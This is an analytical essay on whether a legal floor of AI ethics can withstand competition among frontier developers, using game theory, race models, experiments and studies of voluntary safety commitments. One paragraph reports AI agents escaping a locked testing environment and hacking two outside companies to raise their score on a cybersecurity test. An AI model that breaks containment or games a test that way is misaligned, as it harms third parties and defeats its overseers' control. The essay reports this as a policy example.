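# Can a legally binding minimum of AI ethics hold against commercial competition?

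## The question and the terms it needs

A legal floor is a minimum standard that the law sets for every competitor in a market, leaving each free to do better. Under a minimum wage law, for example, an employer may pay more than the minimum but not less, even if a competitor pays less. Proposals for a floor in artificial intelligence concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models or models close to them. The floor would protect ethical lines, which are limits that a company or a society thinks nobody should cross for commercial advantage. Releasing a model before anyone has checked whether it can help build a biological weapon would cross such a line.

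So far, AI companies have mostly set their own limits. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. Such a framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. Most such risk management remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law. The first question is whether companies can keep to voluntary limits when a rival gains by breaking them. If they can't, the second is whether anyone could enforce a legal minimum.

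### A test and a release date

Suppose a developer has a model ready for sale except for one test, which checks whether the model can break into a company's network without human help. The test needs six more weeks, and a rival will release a comparable model in three. If the developer finishes the test before releasing, some customers will already have signed with the rival. If it releases now and continues testing, it stays ahead of the rival, but any bad result will come when the model is already in use. Its managers may well prefer that both companies finish their tests before releasing, but they can't make the rival do so.

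OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave its GPT-4 model six months of testing. Testers of its later model o3 had days, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, and people involved said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. But in August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its work on a new model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk. Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that month that its most capable models needed no pause, provided it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to go public, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that their release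 schedules might now diverge.

The two companies differed over how much testing and protection was enough, and neither thought it was crossing a line. Managers in the invented case may well see their choice the same way, as a question of whether six more weeks are necessary.

The main American frontier developers in late 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. China has the next largest group. Bengio and colleagues cite figures showing that China produced about 24 percent of the notable models of 2024 and the United States produced 64.5 percent.

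These companies compete for customers, especially businesses. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed Anthropic's lead in June largely to its early focus on business customers. The companies also compete for capital, because it buys computing power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz counted $141 billion raised by Anthropic alone and computing commitments of roughly $800 billion. Bloomberg expected whichever company went public first to gain an immediate advantage in chips, data centres and talent (*Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI*, 2026).

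The need to retain talent sometimes favours restraint over speed. Several senior safety and ethics staff have left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the August pause. Government contracts can discourage restraint. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company has warned investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases.

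"Race dynamics" means the pressure on each competitor to move faster, or take more risk, because rivals may do so first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, applies the idea to states as well as companies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that liability, coordination and the commercial benefits of reliable systems can all alter the outcome, so the pressure need not prevail.

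### Principle, promise, standard, law

"Do not release a model before testing it for serious dangers" can have four quite different kinds of standing.

An ethical principle is a claim about what is right. It applies to a company whether or not the company agrees, and a company that breaks it is blamed but faces no definite consequence.

An ethical minimum becomes a voluntary commitment when a company publicly promises to follow it. No court or regulator can enforce the promise itself, though a regulator may be able to punish the company for deceiving its customers about it. In July 2023 leading American developers made a set of these commitments to the White House, to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* welcomed them but found them vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement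 and timing. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the underlying difficulty is that developers define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own definition, and interpret the results. Center for Data Innovation's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US* (2023) valued the 2023 commitments because companies and officials can write and refine them much faster than a legislature can pass a law. The White House accord of September 2026, which Trump called "morally binding", is also a voluntary commitment. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that it sets no penalties.

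An industry standard is a shared specification of how to do something. For the network test, it would specify which tasks the model attempts, which tools it can use, and what score counts as dangerous. Most standards deal with technical matters like these, and a company that ignores one may lose only compatibility. But a standard can also be enforced from outside. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) gives two examples from finance. A country that fails the money-laundering standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, risks being blacklisted in the financial markets, and national regulators enforce the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. The article responds to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had proposed a US-led standards body for AI at the G7 summit in June. It recommends accepting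 the offer and adding comparable enforcement.

Unlike all of these, a law such as the European Union's AI Act binds companies that never agreed to it, and a public authority applies it. Not every law about AI is a legal floor. A settlement that requires one company to finish its tests is not a floor, because it doesn't bind the company's rivals. A law that forbids companies to go beyond the minimum is not a floor either.

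### Four senses of "non-negotiable"

People who want part of AI ethics to be non-negotiable can mean at least four things, and a rule may be non-negotiable in one sense but not in another.

They may mean that nobody can waive the rule by contract. A worker who agrees in writing to less than the minimum wage can still claim the full amount. Anthropic's limits on military use lack this protection. In that dispute, the company kept to them even though it lost federal business. But the limits bind a customer only through terms that Anthropic sets, and it could leave them out of its next contract.

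Or they may mean that nobody weighs the rule against profit case by case. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, has a legal duty that does require weighing. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, explains that the company must balance the financial interests of its stockholders, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. As the prospectus describes it, this duty does not depend on what OpenAI or Google does. But a board that cut the network test short to protect revenue could argue that it had balanced these interests as the law requires. It would have no such argument under a flat ban on release before the test was complete.

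A third meaning is that the rule holds whatever rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) lists the conditions: OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully rise. Otherwise, the framework requires safeguards when a model's measured danger reaches a threshold, regardless of its expected sales. On paper, then, OpenAI has almost no room to relax its requirements for profit, but it can revise them in response to rivals.

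Finally, they may mean that the rule is hard to repeal. Before 2025 the United States had federal AI safety requirements based on executive orders. Companies could not contract out of them or use a rival's misconduct as a defence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* records that Trump revoked them by executive order after returning to office. A statute is harder to remove than an executive order because a legislature has to vote, while a company's own policy is easier to remove. OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, while the Astra pause was under way.

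A legal floor binds every competitor to the same minimum only if it is non-negotiable in the first three senses. Permanence is a matter of degree, since even a constitution can change.

### What makes a rule enforceable

A rule can be enforced only if it is clear enough to judge whether a company has broken it, someone can find breaches, the penalty matters to the company that pays it, and an authority is willing and able to impose that penalty.

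"Test adequately before release" is unclear, since the company and the inspector can argue endlessly about what is adequate. Whether a company has complied with "Do not release until this test is complete and the regulator has the results" can be answered yes or no. The drafters would still have to deal with doubtful results. OpenAI slowed Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its framework, and a law would need to state whether that doubt is enough to stop a release or only a finding that the model has reached the threshold. The drafters would also have to define release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. A rule that took effect only at public release would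 have come too late for those failures.

Outside testers can currently look for breaches before a model's release only if its developer lets them. Some told reporters in July 2026 that they now get days where they used to get weeks. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that because developers grant access voluntarily, testers "have to stay on their good side". Bengio and colleagues also found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a company's decision that a risk is acceptable.

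Whether a penalty deters a breach depends on the expected penalty, which is the probability that an authority finds and punishes the breach multiplied by the size of the punishment. If that probability is one in ten, a fine of $100 million amounts to an expected penalty of $10 million. If reaching the market three weeks before the rival is worth $50 million, a company that cares only about money will skip the test and risk the fine.

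The authority needs legal powers, staff who understand the technology, and the will to act against companies its own government may regard as national assets. On the day he signed the White House accord, Trump promised that the US government would not limit the development of AI, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). An administration that took that view could leave even a clear statute unenforced.

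### The argument for a legal floor

The core of the argument predates the present race. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, described responsible development as a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly for itself but all end up with a result they like less than if they had cooperated. The paper is mainly about how companies might cooperate. Extending its reasoning to a legal rule requires nine premises.

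1. Safety testing and restraint cost a frontier developer money and time, and the lost time can cost it the advantage of being first.
2. Customers, reputation and existing liability law do not fully repay that cost, because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it.
3. A developer that keeps to an ethical line while its rivals cross it therefore risks losing ground, even if all of them would rather keep to it.
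4. Voluntary commitments do not remove that risk, whether a company makes them alone or together with its rivals, because nobody can enforce them and their makers can revise them.
5. A legal rule that binds every competitor does remove it, provided the expected penalty is larger than the gain from a breach.
6. Lawmakers can write such a rule clearly enough for a court to apply, and can aim it at conduct that matters.
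7. Inspectors can find a breach and prove it in time to make a difference.
8. Developers beyond the law's reach will not gain so much from the rule that they defeat its purpose.
9. Governments will keep the rule, and enforce it, when doing so costs them something.

If all nine premises hold, a legal minimum can protect ethical standards that competition would otherwise weaken. The first four support the claim that goodwill is not enough, and the other five support the claim that law can supply what is missing. A sceptic of regulation can accept the first four and still reject the conclusion, for instance because they think lawmakers write rules too slowly (premise 6) or that a foreign competitor will take the lead (premise 8). A sceptic of self-regulation has to defend premise 4 but need not believe that any government will do better.

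Askell and colleagues acknowledge that first-mover advantages do not always exist, and that late entrants often do better because they can learn from the leader's research and wait for the rules to settle. They present their own analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. If being first is worth little in AI, premise 1 is much weaker, and the premises that depend on it are weaker too. In Gan's economic model of a race between three developers, one company's restraint achieves much less than the same restraint imposed on all, because its rivals slow down only partly in response. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as taking a similar position, that the company will accept embedded evaluators (outside inspectors with continuing, employee-like access to its work) whatever its rivals do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

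## Why competition rewards crossing an ethical line

Suppose two companies, A and B, compete for a market worth 10 units of profit, and each can hold an ethical line or cross it. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one crosses, it reaches customers first and takes the whole market. Each company that crosses also does 2 units of harm to itself and 2 to its rival, because an accident with one company's model drives customers and investors away from both.

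| | B holds the line | B crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds the line** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns −2, B earns 8 |
| **A crosses** | A earns 8, B earns −2 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

A company that crosses the line alone gets the whole market, worth 10, but suffers a harm of 2, so it ends at 8. Its rival sells nothing and suffers the same harm, so it ends at −2. If both cross, each gets half the market, worth 5, but suffers the harm from both crossings, a total of 4, so each ends at 1.

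If A's managers expect B to hold the line, A can earn 8 by crossing or 5 by holding. If they expect B to cross, A can earn 1 by crossing or lose 2 by holding. Crossing is better by 3 in either case, and the same reasoning applies to B's managers. So both companies cross and earn 1 each, although both would rather have held the line and earned 5 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if no one is greedy or reckless. Managers who would give up 2 to stay on the right side of the line will still cross it, because holding costs them 3.

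The gain of 3 is the half of the market that a company wins by crossing, minus the harm it does to itself. The dilemma disappears if either number changes enough. If a company that crossed alone won only 60 percent of the market, it would gain 1 in sales and lose 2 in harm, so it would not cross. A fine of more than 3 would have the same effect if it were certain to be imposed. Harm to anyone else doesn't change the companies' payoffs, so the table would be the same even if every crossing did 50 in harm to the public.

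The table describes a single encounter, but developers release models every few months and watch each other. Suppose the game repeats, and each company holds the line until the other crosses, then crosses in every later round. A company that crosses now gains an extra 3 once, but earns 1 instead of 5 in each later round. Holding the line is better if, after every round, the chance of another round is above three in seven, or about 43 percent.

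Competition therefore doesn't have to end with every firm crossing the line, and some recent models support this. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a full race, while safety research advances at a steady rate. They race when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high. In between, either racing or mutual restraint can sustain itself. According to *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk is high relative to profits, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. But if they can't reliably see whether a rival has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps racing in the hope that the other will stop first.

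Restraint of this kind requires companies to see what their rivals are doing and to expect the competition to continue, and neither is certain in AI. Askell and colleagues point out that if progress is very fast, responsible development may look more like a game that companies play only once. A company that expects the next model to decide who leads has no future cooperation to lose by breaking ranks now.

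### What the race models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race in which each team chooses how careful to be, rather than simply whether to hold or cross the line. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, which runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions), and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as it would mind a disaster).

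When capability ranges from 0 to 1, cutting precautions can matter as much as skill. If the teams also don't know anyone's capability, including their own, two teams with maximum enmity each choose a safety level of one half, which makes the probability of disaster 50 percent. With five such teams, the probability is 80 percent. If enmity is halved, two teams take every precaution, but five teams still face a 60 percent probability of disaster.

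In the race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues, the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the two hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well. A leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions that it would otherwise lack. This complicates the case for openness between competitors. Restraint in the repeated game lasts only if each company can see whether the other has crossed the line, but in this race, seeing how close the other has come raises the risk of disaster.

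These figures depend on a single decisive prize and on teams that would find a rival's success nearly as bad as a catastrophe. A commercial developer presumably wouldn't see a rival's success that way, and it can come second and still sell its product, so *Racing to the Precipice* is better evidence for the direction of each effect than for its size.

A company might still hold back if a mistake could ruin it, since investors ordinarily delay a costly and irreversible step when the outcome is very uncertain. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this caution fails when a catastrophe would strike every competitor alike. A company would then face the same catastrophe whether it or its rival went first, so only the fear of coming second would affect its choice. This argument is too strong if a careful winner is less likely to cause the catastrophe than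 a careless one, because then it matters who goes first and how.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similarly bleak result without that assumption of equal danger. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Splitting the same resources among more firms also increases the share devoted to speed.

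Askell and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument, that if being first is so valuable, drug companies should be racing in the same way. They think the most plausible explanation for why they aren't is that drug makers already pay for much of the damage an unsafe product does, through regulation, self-regulation, liability and lost sales. Together these raise the lowest level of safety to which competition can push a company. They allow for other explanations, such as that a strong technical lead may not be the best strategy in races of this kind. Because drug makers face all four pressures at once, the comparison can't settle how much of the effect comes from the law. But it does mean that fierce competition to be first can coexist with a high minimum level of safety.

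### When carelessness pays everyone in the race

Sceptics of regulation can also find support in the race models. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated a population of developers that race in pairs and gradually copy whatever conduct earns the most. A careless developer works faster than a careful one but risks a setback that wipes out its gains. The model is most interesting when the prize is close and far larger than anything a developer can earn along the way.

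Suppose a careless developer works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one but runs a risk *p* of a setback. If all developers are careless, they reach the prize 1.5 times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. They do better than if all were careful when 1.5 × (1 − *p*) > 1, or when *p* is below about 33 percent.

Whether care spreads through the population requires a separate calculation. Suppose half of a developer's rivals are careful and half careless. A careless developer wins the whole prize against a careful rival and half of it against a careless one. A careful developer wins half the prize against another careful one and nothing against a careless one. Carelessness therefore wins three times as much on average, before accounting for speed and setbacks. With those included, care spreads only if 3 × 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is less than 1, which requires a risk above about 78 percent.

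Below 33 percent, developers as a group do better if they are careless, and above 78 percent they become careful without any rule. Between the two, they would all gain if everyone were careful, but they end up careless anyway. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only in this middle range, and that below it a safety rule would do more harm than good. When the prize is very distant, the problem can reverse. Careful developers then prosper, but in some cases the group would do better if they took more risk.

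But "social welfare" in this model is the developers' average gain. Han and colleagues tested setbacks that spread to other competitors, which did not change the boundaries, but they did not count people outside the race. If a setback also hurts the public, the risk at which universal care becomes best for society falls below 33 percent. The 78 percent threshold does not change, because it depends only on what the developers win and lose. Competition therefore produces the wrong result over a wider range of risks, and the added range is all at the low end, where the model implies that companies should be left alone.

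### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan applies the same kind of reasoning to frontier developers. In Gan's scenario, three developers pass through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Faster research improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but leaves less time for safety research to reduce the danger. When the developers race, each uses half of its computing power for capability research and the period lasts 18 months. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, it would last 69 months.

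The difference comes from how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger for each decision-maker to accept it. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. Under a common rule, a month is worth waiting if it lowers that total by 0.25 percent, which offsets the loss from receiving the rewards a month later. A racing developer would need a reduction of 8.3 percent, 33 times as much. It counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because two other companies share the consequences, and this raises the required reduction from 0.25 to 0.75 percent. The remaining 7.5 percent makes up for worse odds of winning the prize.

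If one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research from 50 percent of computing power to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. When the same rule binds all three, the probability falls to 6 percent. One developer's restraint therefore achieves about 27 percent of the common rule's gain. That is a large benefit from one company's decision, but that company bears a commercial cost from which its rivals gain.

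A legal minimum of safety research reduces risk less than it might seem to if the law doesn't also limit speed. Gan raises the share of computing power that every developer uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent. The racing developers then put all the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 percent. A real company would keep some computing power to serve its customers, but Gan's developers don't because the model gives them no income from doing so. Even so, companies can offset part of a safety improvement by going faster.

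Gan's inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then adjusted the value of a head start until they did. The model therefore calculates how valuable a head start must be for developers to race at that speed, and can't predict how fast they will race. The 69 months correspond to spending only 0.06 percent of computing power on capability research, which would nearly halt it. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most a year, the probability of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

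Because the 75 percent is so high, Gan repeats the calculation with 25 percent.

| | Assumed risk of 75% | Assumed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe when racing | 75% | 25% |
| Probability under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Cut in hazard that a racing developer demands for a month's delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Cut that a common rule demands | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Part of the gap in risk due to the contest for the prize | 65% | 44% |

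The common rule now saves 21 percentage points instead of 69. Developers still race faster than their joint interest would justify, but the main cause is different. In the high-risk case most of the gap comes from the contest for the prize, whereas in the low-risk case slightly more comes from each developer ignoring the danger it creates for the others than from the contest. The contest's share in each case is an average, because it depends on which cause one removes first. In the high-risk case, the share is 91 percent in one order and 39 percent in the other.

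Gan can't make the model reproduce the assumed speed if the assumed risk is below about 11.8 percent. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the risk during an unrestrained takeoff should be higher than these estimates. That is reasonable, but the model gives no numbers for readers who disagree and put the risk at 5 to 10 percent.

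### How people behave when they compete

All of these results follow from assumed payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people recruited online played such a race in pairs, as rival companies. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more in the short term. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, and the player in front at the end won a prize. But the more often players chose Unsafe, the more likely they were to lose all their earnings if they won. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

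The results did not support the researchers' main preregistered predictions. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90 percent were no more careful than those who faced 60 percent, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In later exploratory analyses of 338 players, the best predictor was the rival's last move. In one of these analyses, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe.

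The finding in the paper's title rests on weaker evidence. Players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. This result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis accounts for players' first choices, and is not significant otherwise. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show what people would have done without one. Unlike in the game between A and B, mutual carelessness was not in itself bad for the players. Setbacks and the prize aside, each earned 2 in a round when both chose Unsafe and 1 when both chose Safe.

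Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) did compare people with and without competition, on a far larger scale, in *Competition and moral behavior*. They invited research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and ran 45 of the designs with 18,123 participants. In one, participants solved puzzles, reported their own scores and earned 10 pence for each correct answer they reported. In the competitive version, they could also earn a 70 pence bonus by reporting more correct answers than another participant. The experiment measured immorality by how much people exaggerated their scores.

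Across all 45 designs, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The average effect was a Cohen's *d* of −0.085 (95 percent confidence interval −0.147 to −0.022), which is the difference between the two groups divided by the typical spread among individuals. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. At −0.085, a randomly chosen person from the group without competition would behave better than a randomly chosen competitor about 52 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. Results varied between designs much more than chance would explain. Four produced strong evidence of harm and one produced strong evidence of improvement. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly showed no clear evidence of harm.

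This is weak evidence that competition corrupts people. The argument for a legal floor doesn't depend on that claim, because A's managers have the same morals whether or not B exists, and B changes only how much A loses when they act on them. It is harder to reconcile the argument with the results of the 26 designs in which behaving badly could help someone win, as crossing the line helps A. Those results did not differ detectably from those of the other 19. With so few designs, the comparison could easily miss a real difference, and the sums involved were tiny compared with the value of a lead in AI. Still, the results give little support to the idea that people will cross a line as soon as it pays.

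People inside the industry describe a much stronger pressure. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any company from slowing down alone. The signatories know the business better than any experimenter does, but their claim also gives their employers an excuse to carry on.

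*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports expert opinion on 24 risks. The experts rated competitive dynamics the most severe, tied with dangerous AI capabilities. They estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe within five years if current practice continued, where a catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. They thought practical safeguards could reduce that chance to 10 percent or less, so they did not regard competitive pressure as irresistible.

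### Whether customers reward safety

Competition can also push standards up. If customers prefer safe products, a developer that tests for longer wins their business, and its rivals have to match it. This is the "race to the top" argument. In the game between A and B, suppose customers pay a company an extra 4 for holding the line. If its rival holds, the company earns 9 by holding and 8 by crossing. If its rival crosses, it earns 2 by holding and 1 by crossing. Both companies therefore hold the line without any law, as they would with any premium above 3.

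Askell and colleagues accept much of this. Buyers who know how safe a product is will avoid a dangerous one or pay less for it. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has a reputation to protect. Motives other than profit mostly favour responsibility too, because the people in companies care what their products do. Askell and colleagues even warn that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can help make them so.

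The argument is strongest for harms that a buyer can see and would suffer. Before signing a contract, a bank can test a model on its own software to see whether the model introduces errors, deletes files or exposes confidential data. It can also change supplier afterwards. Developers that sell to businesses therefore have good reason to compete on avoiding these harms. Anthropic's success with business customers fits the argument, although those customers may simply have wanted a model that writes good code.

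Buyers can't see other dangers. The bank can't tell whether the developer finished testing whether the model could help with biological weapons, or how the model would behave in situations that its trials never produced. Askell and colleagues compare such customers to people who rely on aviation software but can't judge it. Waiting to learn from accidents is a bad method when the first one may be irreversible. Sometimes the developer doesn't know how safe its model is either, so customers can reward it only for seeming safe. Neural networks are hard to interpret, and a company that sincerely overrates its model's safety will spend too little on precautions.

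Better information would not help with harms to people who did not buy the product. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. A model that helps an attacker break into a hospital's network harms patients who never chose it. Some buyers may even prefer the less restrained product. Facial recognition that can track political opponents is worth more to a government that wants to track them, and Microsoft cited the potential for such abuse as a reason to regulate the technology. Askell and colleagues explain that if nobody can hold a company liable for misuse, safeguards may cost it more than they bring in.

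In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Customers had no chance to reject the product, because the damage happened during testing. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, and in August OpenAI slowed Astra while Anthropic carried on. Harm to outsiders can return to the company that caused it, as the 2 does in the game, and after a public failure enough of it may return to change a decision.

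How much a developer loses by causing harm depends on who is hurt and how badly. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, and developers and public authorities to be the most responsible for preventing harm. A developer's losses also stop growing once a disaster is bad enough to bankrupt it. A disaster ten times worse would cost it nothing more, so neither its customers nor its creditors can give it a financial reason to prevent the additional harm.

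## What companies' own promises have achieved under competition

Customers and creditors reward only part of a developer's caution, so the rest depends on what the company chooses to do without that reward. Most leading developers have written down some of those choices as promises. Researchers have since examined whether the companies can show that they kept their promises, and how much the promises, as worded, require.

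### Scores on the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined a year later. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. For each indicator, they searched what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. A company earned the point if its documents showed it had done what it promised, and got nothing if they showed too little or if no document turned up. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed 75.6 percent of the time, then settled their disagreements with their co-authors.

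The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 percent), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple came last with 13.3 percent.

Some points were easy to earn because the promises were loose. For example, the companies had committed to "protecting children", and Meta got that point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse material there. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere.

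The weakest area was the security of model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy to run the model. Companies averaged 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9 percent, but that doesn't fit the individual scores.) Rewards for outsiders who report flaws averaged 34.4 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. All 16 companies did report what their models can do, but Wang and colleagues remark that the market gives them a reason to do this anyway.

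This is roughly what one would expect if competition shapes which promises companies keep. Publishing a model's capabilities helps to sell it, while guarding its weights costs money and few buyers can check the result. But companies also have the best excuse for staying silent about security, since details could help a thief. The study can't distinguish a secret security programme from a missing one, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything.

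Another result fits the race argument less well. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74.4 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. The companies under the most competitive pressure at the frontier scored best. They may have had more staff to write documents and more journalists asking for them. Some of the commitments also suited them better, because several of the other signatories do little model development. Nobody measured what the companies did before signing, so OpenAI could have scored 83.3 percent whether the promise changed a great deal or nothing at all.

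### What the safety frameworks oblige a company to do

Companies write their own frontier safety frameworks, which are more detailed than the White House commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 8 percent for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

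Every framework scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company will accept. Most use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most companies promise only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". The managers with the unfinished network test could consider a delay, decide against it and release at once without breaking such a promise.

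These low marks partly reflect a demanding standard. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their procedures, while a developer whose tests go out of date within months has some reason to avoid precise wording. Stelling and colleagues also scored companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company may do more or less than it has written down.

But much of what is missing already exists somewhere in the industry. A company that adopted the best commitment in any framework for each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where such a company would score 75 percent and the median is 20. Governance covers questions like who can stop a release and who audits the decision, which companies can answer without a scientific breakthrough. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive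 dedicated to risk was also zero. Both arrangements would put someone inside the company in a position to resist a commercial decision, which may explain why they are useful but rare.

California's SB 53 now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. A developer is less likely to violate a framework that promises little, so the law gives companies some reason to keep their wording loose.

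### How the promises changed as rivals advanced

Companies often revise their frameworks, and not every revision weakens them. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. That is a sensible reason, but the change also saves time, which helps a company under competition. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. They also found that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening unless the company publishes its changes and reasons, as Anthropic does.

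Competitor clauses, like the one OpenAI added in April 2025, are easier to interpret because the company names its rivals as the reason for relaxing its safeguards. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had no such clause and allowed the company to deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". The company reasoned that such a release could raise the risk to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own precautions could reduce it. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's and to share information that would prove it.

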